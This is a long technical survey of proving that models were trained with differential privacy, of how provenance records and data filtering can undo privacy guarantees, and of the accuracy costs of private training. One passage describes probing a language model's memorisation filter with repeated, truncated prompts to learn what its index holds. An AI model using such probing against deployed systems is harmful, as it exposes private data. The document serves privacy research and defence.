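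A trainer who forges only a few steps may well escape detection, so it matters how much damage those steps can do. Ge and colleagues forged 50 steps to pull private models towards more accurate, non-private ones. Scores rose by less than one point on five of six tasks and by 2.3 points on the sixth. On the two tasks where they ran membership inference attacks, they found no measurable extra leakage.

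But a trainer who wanted to expose one patient could do far more damage. Forging M of T steps on N records can multiply ε by about 2N√(M/T) in the worst case, according to the researchers' approximate formula. With 10,000 records and 10 forged steps out of 10,000, ε could grow by a factor of about 630, and the trainer would have a 35% chance of escaping detection. An insider who wants to leak a particular record might do this, though the researchers argue that a company seeking accuracy has little reason to.

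The outsider must also trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way into the enclave.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince an outsider that it ran an agreed program correctly, without revealing the program's private inputs. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies such proofs to a method for training decision trees, sets out three requirements. An honest trainer must always be able to produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset that yields the committed model under the agreed training program. The proof must reveal nothing about the data or the model beyond their commitments.

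Confidential-DPproof, the system that Shamsabadi and colleagues built, applies this to DP-SGD. The trainer and an auditor proceed as follows:

1. The trainer announces ε and δ. The two sides agree on the loss function, batch size, clipping norm, noise multiplier, learning rate and number of steps.
2. The trainer commits to the dataset. For each value x, the trainer holds x and a tag M, while the auditor holds two secret keys, K and Δ, such that M = K + xΔ. The auditor cannot work out x, and the trainer cannot change x without knowing Δ, because the tag would no longer match.
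3. The trainer commits to a random number k. The auditor then sends back a random number r with a signature that covers r and the commitment.
4. The trainer combines the two numbers into a seed, s = k XOR r. XOR compares them bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ, so 1010 and 0110 give 1100.
5. The trainer runs DP-SGD, using s to generate all the randomness. It proves that it formed the batches, clipped each gradient, added the noise and updated the model correctly, for exactly the agreed number of steps.
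6. The auditor checks the proof and runs a public accountant on the agreed settings to confirm ε.

The trainer and the auditor must both contribute to the seed, because either could misuse a seed chosen alone. A trainer who chose it could repeat the training with many seeds and keep the most accurate model, or look for a seed that gives unusually small noise. Either would break the privacy guarantee, which holds only if nobody selects the noise. An auditor who chose the seed could work out the noise and use it to learn about the patients. In Confidential-DPproof, the trainer fixes k before seeing r, and the auditor never sees k, so neither can steer the seed and only the trainer knows it.

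The largest demonstration trained a logistic regression model on CIFAR-10, using 4,096 features per image from a network already trained on public data. The model reached 91% accuracy with a certified ε of 0.55, but the proof took about 100 hours for only 225 training steps. Proving the gradient of a single image took about 1.5 seconds, so a batch of 1,024 took about 25 minutes. A model with 80% accuracy and an ε of 0.18 took four hours. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) adds that the two sides have to exchange a lot of data.

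The certified ε is also not strictly proved for the training that took place, because Confidential-DPproof shuffles the data and cuts them into batches, while its accountant assumes that each batch is an independent random sample. Shamsabadi and colleagues say they could add independent random sampling with negligible overhead. They treat the correctness of the accountant itself as out of scope.

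### Newer proofs

Confidential-DPproof convinces only the auditor who took part. In VeriDP, the trainer proves each training step separately and folds the proofs into one certificate that anyone can check. The certificate stays at about 4 kilobytes however long training lasts, and checking it usually takes a few milliseconds.

Producing the proof is still slow. For the largest model, an image classifier called ResNet18 with 11.2 million parameters, proving 20 batches on one processor core took 86 minutes and used 4.3 gigabytes of memory. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report about 8.3 seconds per image, so proving a single pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take nearly five days.

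VeriDP also works without the auditor's random number. The trainer commits to k and gets r by hashing that commitment together with details of the training run. A trainer could still try many values of k in private before publishing a commitment. The researchers say the design prevents this, but an outsider should still insist that the trainer publish the commitment before training and mix in public randomness that the trainer cannot predict, as the researchers also recommend.

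Bell and colleagues made verification less work by changing the training method. Their method applies to convex problems such as logistic regression, where any point with a zero gradient is an optimal solution. A verifier can therefore check that a solution is nearly optimal without retracing the steps that led to it, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one.

The training runs in about log₂(n) phases for n records, each using half as many records as the one before. Each phase penalises solutions that move far from the previous one, and the penalty gets stronger with each phase. The penalty limits how far any one record can shift the solution, so a known amount of noise is enough to hide that record. The proof has to cover only one gradient per record. On a dataset the size of MNIST, it took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the earlier approach.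 The method does not cover neural networks, because training them is not a convex problem.

In *PoT*, Sun and Zhang (2023) propose a broader "Proof of Training". A trusted body such as a government agency would check proofs about the quality of the data and the training procedure, then endorse the model. Copyright owners could afterwards ask whether the training data included their work, and receive a hash-tree proof of the answer, whether yes or no. Sun and Zhang measured only this last part. Checking 1,000 answers about CIFAR-10 images took between 0.05 and 17 seconds with SHA-256, depending on how many of the images were in the training set. Their design requires the trainer to release its random seeds, which would undo differential privacy by revealing the noise.

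For large language models, proofs of private training remain far less practical than secure hardware. Ge and colleagues put the overhead of existing proofs at more than 1,000-fold even for models with about 10 million parameters. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists a 2026 system, VeriLoRA, for proving the fine-tuning of language models. Simpler calculations have become much faster to prove. For private data analysis with many participants, *VDDP* (2025) reports proving times 50 to about 4 million times shorter than an earlier system's, but it does not cover model training.

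| System | What an outsider must trust | Largest model shown | Time | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | The chip's manufacturer, and that a few forged steps do little harm | About 355 million parameters, adapted with LoRA | 4.4–14.9% more than ordinary DP-SGD | One GPU and a 64-processor enclave with 512 GB |
| Confidential-DPproof | The auditor who took part, and the accountant | Logistic regression on 4,096 features | About 100 hours for 225 steps | Two cloud machines |
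| VeriDP | The cryptography, the accountant, and that the trainer did not try many seeds | 11.2 million parameters | 86 minutes for 20 batches | One processor core, 4.3 GB |
| Bell and colleagues | The auditor who took part, in the version they tested | Logistic regression with two classes | 3 hours | A laptop |

The hospital group could use attestation for its X-ray model now. A zero-knowledge proof would be practical only if the group kept the base model fixed and trained a simple classifier on top.

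### What a valid proof leaves open

All these methods check what the trainer did with the data, not whether the data were sound. A proof, like a provenance record, can therefore be valid even when the data are poisoned.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trainer can also weaken the guarantee by copying a person's record several times before committing to the dataset. Confidential-DPproof would still issue a valid certificate, because the trainer ran DP-SGD correctly on the data it committed to. But with ten copies and a certified ε of 0.55, the guarantee for that person could be as weak as ε = 5.5.

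Wrong source labels have the same effect without any copying. If the group lists one patient's scans under several patient numbers, the proof covers each number separately, and the patient gets a weaker guarantee than the certificate states.

Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their own record, so that the trainer can prove that every record carries a different person's signature. The privacy proof needs this fact but cannot establish it, so provenance records would supply it. They leave an efficient version and its security proof to future work. Patients do not normally hold signing keys, so the hospital group's clinics would probably have to sign for them, and an outsider would have to trust the clinics not to invent patients.

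Processing the scans before the commitment can also weaken the privacy guarantee. If the engineers adjust every scan using an average over all the scans, each adjusted scan contains a little information about the others, so clipping one adjusted scan's gradient no longer limits everything the original scan contributed. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest extending the proof to show that no such mixing took place.

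Finally, the group could obtain a certificate for one model and sell access to another. A customer who sees only answers cannot detect the switch. Luck and colleagues describe a remedy in which the server sends each answer with a zero-knowledge proof that it came from the certified model. An auditor with access to the server could instead compare the hash of the running model with the one on the certificate, which takes far less computation but covers only the moment of the check.

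## Where do provenance records and differential privacy conflict?

Unlike a commitment, an ordinary provenance record can reveal a lot about the hospital group's patients. Using such records to choose training data can also undo the privacy guarantee. Training with differential privacy weakens some of the tests that trace a model's behaviour back to its data.

### Provenance records as membership lists

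A manifest with a hash for every scan is a membership list. An attacker who has a copy of someone's scan can hash the file and look for the hash in the manifest. This shows with certainty whether the scan is on the list and requires no queries to the model, so the result is the same whether the group trained with ε = 1 or ε = 100.

Short records are at risk even from attackers who have no copy, because an attacker can guess their contents. Suppose each record in a table consists of a date of birth, a sex and one of 1,000 diagnosis codes. A century of birth dates gives about 73 million possible records, and a laptop that computes a million hashes a second could try them all in about 73 seconds. An attacker who already knows a neighbour's sex and date of birth has only 1,000 possible records to try, and a match probably reveals the diagnosis.

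The usual remedy is a salt, a long random number that the software adds to a record before hashing it. Each record needs its own salt, and the group must keep the salts secret. An attacker would then have to guess the salt as well as the record, which is infeasible. The salted hash also works as a commitment, so the group can later prove that a record was in the dataset by revealing that record and its salt, without exposing the others.

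Storing millions of salts is awkward, so the group can compute each one from a single secret key and the record's number, using a keyed hash function such as HMAC. A simpler design hashes the record itself with the key, but identical records then have identical hashes, so a reader can see when two clinics hold the same file. An auditor who receives the key to check one record can also test guesses about all the others.

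Hash trees also need salts. A patient who checks one scan against the signed root receives about 20 other hashes, one of which may be the hash of a single neighbouring record. Without salts, the patient could test guesses about that record by hashing them.

The group can also publish less. One hash for each clinic's monthly export may be enough for customers, while an auditor sees more detail and only the data team can link scans to patients. But even coarse records can reveal membership. If a patient withdraws consent and the next manifest lists 19,999 scans instead of 20,000, anyone who knows about the request can infer that the patient was in the dataset. If the manifests are stored in an append-only ledger, the group cannot remove them later.

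Restricting access to the records is not enough if a public service uses them to answer questions. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, studied filters that stop a language model from repeating its training data. To test whether a text is in the filter's index, an attacker repeats it many times in a prompt and cuts the last copy just short of its end. A capable model would normally complete the pattern, so if it doesn't, the filter probably blocked the answer. A similar attack on GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, suggested that its training data ended in October 2021.

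In a simulation, an attack recovered about 90% of 1,000 private login keys that were in a filter's index but not in the model's training data. The attack took an average of roughly 340,000 queries. DP-SGD cannot prevent this, because the leak comes from the index rather than the model.

Records of customers' queries can leak in the same way. Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a security filter that stores a fingerprint of every query and rejects near-duplicates. They submitted 2,000 images, half of which other users had already sent, and identified all of the previously sent images with no false positives.

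### When one record changes the fate of many

DP-SGD's guarantee compares datasets as they enter training, but patients need a guarantee about the data the group collected. Filtering can turn a difference of one collected record into a difference of many training records.

Suppose Clinic 4 has 100 records and the group uses the source filter described earlier, which drops a clinic if the model does better without it. With one particular patient's record, the clinic just passes and all 100 records enter training. Without that record, the clinic just fails and the group drops the other 99. Removing one record from the collected data therefore removes 100 from the training set. If training has ε = 0.5, group privacy gives that patient only ε = 100 × 0.5 = 50. The multiplier e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

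That is the worst case, but researchers have measured a large loss from a common kind of filtering. Hashes in manifests make exact duplicates easy to find, and removing duplicates normally helps privacy. Debenedetti and colleagues turned this step into an attack. They made 256 altered copies of one CIFAR-10 image, each similar enough to the original to count as its duplicate but not similar enough to the other copies. If the original was in the dataset, the software treated them all as duplicates. If it was absent, the software kept every copy. One image therefore changed 256 others in the training set, and an attack on the finished models gave these results:

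| ε calculated for DP-SGD alone | ε of the whole system, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

DP-SGD worked correctly in every case, but its ε did not cover the deduplication. The researchers still recommend removing duplicates, because leaving them in is usually the greater privacy risk.

Filters against poisoning can also reveal who took part in training. In federated learning, the FoolsGold defence reduces the influence of participants whose updates look alike, since they may be one attacker with several accounts. An attacker who wants to know whether someone is taking part can join with data similar to that person's. If the model fails to learn the attacker's data, the defence has probably matched the attacker's updates to that person's. In a small test with five participants, this attack was right 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for an attack that did not exploit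 the defence.

Private records can leak even if the model never trains on them. The hospital group adds public images for rare conditions, and it might choose those most similar to its own scans. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) attacked this kind of selection using a public pool of 12.8 million images. One popular method scores each public image by its closest match among the private ones. When images were selected this way, the researchers could use the list of selected images alone to identify the private images that were the closest match for at least one public image.

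A manifest of the chosen public images could therefore reveal which patients' scans guided the choice. The risk varies a lot between datasets. In one medical collection, 98% of the private images were not the closest match for any public image, which protected them from this attack.

Wahdany and colleagues also considered an attacker who can only query the finished model. The attacker plants public images with odd captions, designing each image to be selected only if a particular private image is present, then checks whether the model has learned the captions. With 100 private satellite images, the researchers calculated that the attack would identify 21.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. They based this calculation on which planted images the method selected, after confirming separately that models learn such captions.

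### How to filter without losing the guarantee

The simplest remedy is a rule that the group fixes in advance and applies to each record separately, such as accepting only signed scans from licensed hospitals. Removing one patient's record then changes the training set by at most one record. The group can still discard individual corrupt scans under such a rule, but if it discards a clinic's whole export because one scan is corrupt, a single record can again change the training set by many records.

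Another option is to fit the filter on public data, which Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024) discuss in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*. The group could train a detector of abnormal images on public X-rays and apply it to each private scan. This requires good public data, and it does not fix the source filter, because testing a clinic on public scans still involves training on that clinic's private records.

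The engineers can also make the selection private by training the filter's test models with DP-SGD and comparing them on public scans. They would then add the selection's ε to that of training. In the illustration, ε = 0.5 for each step would give a total of 1 instead of 50. With ten clinics, the filter needs 11 models, and each patient's records go into ten of them. By simple addition, keeping the selection's total at 0.5 would require ε = 0.05 per model, and the noise this requires could easily hide whether a clinic's data helps.

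Private selection worked well against the attack by Wahdany and colleagues. With 1,000 private images from CIFAR-10, the attack's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 98.4% to 5.4% with ε = 100, and to 1.1% with ε = 10. They leave measuring the loss of accuracy to future work.

Making the clinic the unit of privacy helps if the group judges each clinic only on its own data, because one clinic can then change only its own part of the training set. The source filter instead tests each clinic together with the others, so Clinic 4's records can affect whether Clinic 5 stays. Clinic-level privacy is also impractical with only ten clinics, but the approach could suit a service with thousands of devices.

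If the group has to use ordinary preprocessing, it may be able to calculate how much this weakens the privacy guarantee. Hu and colleagues multiply the number of other records that one person's data can affect by the largest possible change to any one of them. When missing values are filled in with the dataset's average, one person's data may affect many records, but it changes each one only slightly. For a single result protected by Gaussian noise, their formula implies that filling gaps in 500 of 10,000 records raises ε from 0.5 to about 0.74, and most of that increase comes from loose bounds in the proof.

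This calculation helps little with the source filter, because dropping a record counts as a large change. For DP-SGD with random sampling, the paper's summary of results includes bounds for rescaling and compressing features, but none for filling in missing values or removing duplicates.

The engineers also use propose-test-release for datasets where one record might have an unusually large effect. They propose a limit on the preprocessing's sensitivity, then estimate, with added noise, how many records would have to change to exceed it. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, they release no model unless the noisy estimate exceeds about 24. For the source filter, they would have to work out how many records would need to change to push any clinic across the threshold, which would take too much retraining to be practical.

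*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) states that combining differential privacy with other defences uses no additional privacy budget. This is true of steps that use only the private model's output and of fixed rules that treat each record separately, but the deduplication results show that it is not true of every filter. Since a proof of private training covers only the data that entered training, the group's manifest should also include the filtering rule and any ε used in filtering.

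### Proving that a model used someone's data

Someone who suspects that a company trained a model on their photographs without permission usually cannot see the company's provenance records. They can query the model for signs that the photographs were in its training data, but training with differential privacy suppresses those signs.

*Anonymity Unveiled* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) describes MembershipTracker, a tool that strengthens the signs that a model trained on someone's data. The owner blends coloured stripes into their photographs and adds a noise pattern before publishing them, so that a model trained on them will tend to memorise them. The owner later compares the model's average loss on all the marked photographs with its average loss on similarly marked sets that were not in the training data. An unusually low average on the owner's set suggests that the model trained on it.

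In tests on CIFAR-100, each owner had 25 marked images in a training set of 25,000. The researchers chose the threshold that caught every owner whose images were in the training data, then measured how often it falsely flagged other sets:

| DP-SGD noise multiplier | False-positive rate | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 66.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 60.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.02% | 57.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.38% | 54.7% |
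| 0.2 | 1.07% | 51.6% |
| 0.3 | 3.10% | 50.0% |

MembershipTracker still worked when the noise made the model much less accurate. But the results do not include values of ε, and the noise multipliers are small. In the language-model experiment described earlier, even ε = 8 required a multiplier of about 0.69. The results therefore do not show that the tool would work on a model with a meaningful privacy guarantee.

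Pooling many images makes the tool hard to suppress. At a multiplier of 0.01, the false-positive rate was 47% for a test on single images and 0.01% for the pooled test. This is consistent with the privacy guarantee, because ε = 1 for each image becomes ε = 25 for a set of 25. But if the unit of privacy is the owner, ε = 1 means that a test with a false-positive rate of 1% can detect at most about 2.7% of owners, no matter how many images each one has.

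Mu, Pang and Zhu (2022), in *Data Provenance via Differential Auditing*, propose a test that needs no marks or shadow models. The auditor alters each record and measures how much the model's output changes. Training records tend to produce larger changes, because the model fits the originals unusually closely. In one version, the auditor adds a pattern chosen to increase the model's error. In another, the auditor learns a transformation that separates training records from others. The auditor then judges a person's records as a group. The "differential" in the method's name does not refer to differential privacy. A differential privacy guarantee limits this test as it does any other, so the test should also work best when a person has many records and the unit of privacy is a single record.

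Szyller and Asokan (2022) measured the effect of DP-SGD on three other tests in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*. A backdoor watermark is a set of unusual images with chosen labels, which the model's owner adds to training and later uses to recognise stolen copies. Radioactive data are training images with subtle changes that push a model in a chosen direction, so that a model trained on them has a lower loss on the changed images than on the originals. With ε = 3, the results were:

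| | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark accuracy, ordinary training | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Watermark accuracy, DP-SGD | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| Radioactive data score, ordinary training | 0.284 | 0.191 | 0.202 |
| Radioactive data score, DP-SGD | 0.091 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The watermark depends on memorising 100 outliers, which DP-SGD prevents. The radioactive images made up 10% of the training data and all pushed the model in a few shared directions, so their scores stayed well above the researchers' threshold of 0.01. But the private CIFAR-10 model was only 38% accurate, so that column is weak evidence about models accurate enough to use.

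The third test, dataset inference, compares how far training records and other records lie from a model's decision boundaries. DP-SGD did not weaken the test, but the test sometimes identified an independently trained model as stolen because its training set was similar to the original model's.

Szyller and Asokan restored most of the watermark by training on its images without clipping or noise. Accuracy on the watermark rose to 97% for digits, 99% for clothing and 67% for CIFAR-10. They leave open whether such a model is still differentially private. If the watermark images are public and the owner chose them without looking at the private data, the privacy guarantee should hold, because the extra steps use no private records. This method cannot help someone whose photographs are among the private records, because exempting those photographs from DP-SGD would remove their protection.

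People therefore cannot rely on querying a model to prove that it used their data, and a failed test is not evidence that the company left their data out. Provenance records can provide the proof instead. The hospital group could give each patient a receipt containing the salt for their record and the record's path through the hash tree, and the patient could check the receipt against the signed root. A company that took photographs without permission would not issue receipts, so the photographs' owners would probably need a court or regulator to inspect the company's training data.

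### Tracing a fault in a private model

Limiting each record's influence may also make faults harder to trace. Suppose the X-ray model misses a certain kind of fracture in 10% of training runs, and the engineers remove one suspicious scan to see whether the rate changes. At ε = 0.1, with a negligible δ, the rate without the scan must be between about 9.0% and 11.1%. Detecting a difference that small would usually take more than 10,000 training runs with the scan and as many without it.

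This follows from the definition of differential privacy, but it does not show how well the forensic methods described earlier would work on a private model. Those methods compare each training scan's gradient with that of the misclassified scan instead of retraining for every record, and engineers who hold the training data can still do this. Experiments would need to test whether the resulting ranking remains accurate after clipping and noise.

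DP-SGD may often suppress the faults that would be hardest to trace. The watermark results are indirect evidence for this. DP-SGD largely removed the effect of a few outliers but left much of the effect of many images that pushed the model in the same direction, and the language-model backdoor described earlier followed the same pattern. If a fault survives private training, many records have probably contributed to it, so testing whole clinics or scanners may work better than testing single scans.

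To keep tracing possible, the group can store each scan's source and a log of the batches that included it, under the same protection as the scans. Using these records internally does not weaken the guarantee for a model that the group has already released. Publishing the findings might weaken it, because naming the scans that caused a fault reveals that they were in the training data. If the group then removes those scans and releases a new model, it has filtered on private data and needs to include that filtering in its privacy accounting as well.

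### Measured and conjectured interactions

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, surveyed how defences affect risks that they were not designed for. They propose that overfitting and memorisation explain most of these effects, and they mark whether the evidence for each explanation is experimental, theoretical or conjectured. The survey does not cover signed provenance records. Its closest topics are watermarking, fingerprinting (recognising a copied model from its behaviour) and the removal of outliers to prevent poisoning:

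| Effect | Evidence in the survey |
|---|---|
| Differential privacy reduces membership inference | Experiments, and proofs for independent records |
| Differential privacy changes the risk of poisoning | Conflicting experiments, with the cause unresolved |
| Removing outliers exposes other records to membership inference | Experiments |
| Watermarking increases membership inference | Conjecture, based on studies of poisoning |

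The result on outliers matters for any filter because removing the most exposed records and retraining makes the model memorise others that were previously safer. Wahdany and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed the most vulnerable private images before selecting public ones.

Duddu and colleagues also predicted two new effects from their explanation and tested them, but these effects concerned fairness and explanations of a model's decisions, not differential privacy.

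Later work covers combinations of defences but does not test this one. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* describes a way to predict conflicts by comparing defences in pairs, though it does not account for the model's accuracy. In 2025, the *Amulet* library could not yet combine two defences that act during training, such as DP-SGD and training on adversarial examples.

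## What do the defences cost, and who uses them?

Private training usually makes a model less accurate. Published drops in accuracy range from under two percentage points to nearly fifty, depending mainly on how much private data the engineers have and what the model learned beforehand.

### Image classifiers

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, used DP-SGD with a single image as the unit of privacy. Their classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 alone, with δ = 0.00001, were 56.8% accurate at ε = 1 and 81.4% accurate at ε = 8. The previous record was 71.7% at ε = 7.5. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they reached 32.4% at ε = 8. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, report that later work raised this to 39.4%, while the best model trained only on ImageNet and without differential privacy was at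 least 86.7% accurate.

The loss of accuracy was far smaller when the model had already trained without privacy on other images. De and colleagues took a network trained on JFT-4B, a huge image collection held by Google, and adapted it to ImageNet with DP-SGD. At δ = 0.0000008, it was 84.4% accurate at ε = 1 and 86.7% at ε = 8. The same network adapted without privacy reached 88.5%. These values of ε do not include the privacy lost when the researchers tried many training settings on the private data and chose between them.

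Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini doubt that results from pretraining on public data carry over to sensitive data. When researchers pretrain on ImageNet and adapt to CIFAR-10, which stands in for private data, every CIFAR-10 class has a matching label in ImageNet. Medical images are a harder test because the web contains few images like them.

Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, ran that test on chest X-rays (CheXpert) and photographs of the retina (EyePACS). They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained all of it. The table gives the AUC for diagnosis, where 50% is guessing:

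| Dataset | δ | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, 224,316 images | 0.000001 | 78.5% | 79.4% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| EyePACS, 35,126 training images | 0.00001 | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

A network of the same type was 94.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. Several techniques that De and colleagues had used to improve CIFAR-10 results had mixed effects on the medical images. The guarantee covers each image separately, and CheXpert has about 3.5 images per patient, so the protection for a patient is weaker than the table suggests.

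### Private chest X-ray models

The closest published test to the hospital group's model is by Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*. They trained classifiers with 49.5 million parameters to recognise five findings in chest X-rays, again with one image as the unit of privacy. They repeated this on five datasets from four countries, starting from five different sets of parameters. These are the average AUCs:

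| What the model trained on first | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 9 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.1% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| ImageNet, with labels | 66.8% | 72.6% | 84.6% |
| 1.7 billion web images, without labels | 73.2% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| Other chest X-rays, ordinary training | 82.1% | 83.0% | 87.1% |
| Other chest X-rays, private training | 77.2% | 77.9% | 84.4% |

Without differential privacy, the choice of base model hardly matters, since the four pretrained models are within three points of each other. At ε ≤ 1, the gap between the best and worst is 15 points. The hospital group's supplier trained its base model on general images, so the group might lose about 18 points by adding strong differential privacy. With a base model trained on X-rays, it might lose about five points.

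### Why more data, larger batches and pretraining help

With more data, each record appears in a smaller share of the training batches, so less noise is needed to reach the same ε. In the X-ray study, models pretrained on ImageNet lost 29 points at ε ≤ 1 on the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images. On the other four datasets, which had 78,000 to 138,000, they lost 13 to 17 points.

Larger batches help because DP-SGD divides the noise by the batch size. In the earlier example, a batch of 500 scans left noise of 0.002 in each parameter's average gradient, and a batch of 5,000 would leave 0.0002. Each scan would then be in more batches, which raises ε, so the engineers would have to add some noise to compensate. Up to a point, the average gradient would still be less noisy than with the smaller batch.

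The benefit also depends on having enough data. When Mokhtari and colleagues raised the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096, results improved in 80% of their experiments on CheXpert but not on EyePACS. They kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so larger batches meant fewer training steps. EyePACS has about a sixth as many training images, and models trained on it probably took too few steps to learn well.

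Pretraining helps because the model has less to learn from noisy gradients. It can also let engineers train fewer parameters, which reduces the total noise because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains. Clipping limits each record's gradient to the same maximum length however many parameters are trained.

*DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts language models with differential privacy by training only selected layers. At ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, it raised the average accuracy of OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, from a baseline of 65.0% to 67.3% on four classification tasks. Choosing the layers required information about the private data, so the researchers used 0.3 of their ε to generate synthetic examples and chose the layers from those. Training fewer parameters is not always better. LoRA trains far fewer than either DP-SelFT or the baseline, and it averaged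 only 58.4% on the same model.

### Is public data really public?

Pretraining on web data moves some of the privacy risk to people whose details appear online. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini point out that people post personal details, such as an email address on a research paper, for a particular purpose, and that others may post information about them without their knowledge. A model can memorise this information during pretraining and repeat it later, even if its developers adapted it with DP-SGD and advertise it as private. The researchers argue that advertising such a model as private could damage public trust in differential privacy.

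The objection is correct about whom the guarantee covers, but private adaptation is still useful because it protects the clinics' patients. The hospital group should state which data that protection covers. It could also look for a base model trained only on data that people agreed to share, and it would need provenance records from the supplier to check this.

Another option is to make the pretraining private too. In the X-ray study, this lowered the average AUC at ε ≤ 1 from 82.1% to 77.2%, which was still four points higher than with non-private pretraining on 1.7 billion ordinary web images. The private pretraining used far fewer images, but they were more relevant to the task.

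Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also note that the models that gain most from pretraining are often too large to run on a user's own device. Users then have to send their private data to someone else's server, a problem that private pretraining does not solve.

### VaultGemma

Google used DP-SGD to pretrain a language model with 1 billion parameters from scratch, which Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe in *VaultGemma*. The model's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

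VaultGemma's training run took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with about 518,000 sequences in an average batch. That comes to roughly 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training with the same computing budget. They also found that raising ε brings diminishing benefits unless the developer also adds data or computing power.

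The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

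Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is due partly to Gemma 3's newer design and not just to privacy, since VaultGemma is based on Gemma 2.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B. The two models trained on the same mixture of data, but Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters. The researchers asked each model to write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check what share of the claims the real Wikipedia article supported. On science topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the real articles did not exist when it was trained. On topics in AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, Gemma 2 2B 49.4%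 and GPT-2 27.7%.

### Learning new facts privately

Ramesh and colleagues also adapted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that it had not seen before. They used LoRA, with a 512-token sequence as the unit of privacy. These are the shares of supported claims:

| Training | Topics in AI | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Adapted, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
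| Adapted, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Adapted, no privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

At ε = 8, the model had learned little or nothing about the AI topics, most of which were too recent to be in its original training data. Human readers found a similar pattern at ε = 16. Among the better articles, they judged that the source supported 32% of the private model's claims and 54% of the ordinary model's.

A model trained with differential privacy has difficulty learning a fact that appears in only one or two sequences, because the guarantee limits the effect of each sequence. The researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it, and at ε = 13 or below, the model did not learn even facts that appeared that often.

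Private models made false statements about what they had failed to learn, rather than leaving it out. This matters if a hospital wants a model to write reports rather than choose between a few diagnoses. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant damage to facts that GPT-J had already learned, so private adaptation seems safer for training a model to do a task than for adding new facts.

### Rare groups can lose more

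Small groups pose a similar problem to rare facts. Suppose 200 scans in a batch of 500 show a common condition and two show a rare one. With a clipping norm of 1, the common condition can move the average gradient by up to 0.4, while the rare one can move it by at most 0.004. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in each parameter is 0.002, which can easily hide much of what the model would learn from the two rare scans. Clipping may make this worse, because scans that the model gets wrong tend to have larger gradients, which clipping shortens more.

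*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that private training reduced accuracy unequally across groups in both image and text models. A privately trained gender classifier was much less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and the gap was wider than in the ordinary model. In one experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), private training reduced accuracy by 7 points on the well-represented classes and by 68 points on an under-represented one.

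A group's size does not fully explain its losses. On two of the same paper's datasets, Adult and Dutch, the minority group did not always lose more. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) reports that a group's share of the data does not fully explain its losses in private image generators either. How hard a group's records are to learn probably matters too.

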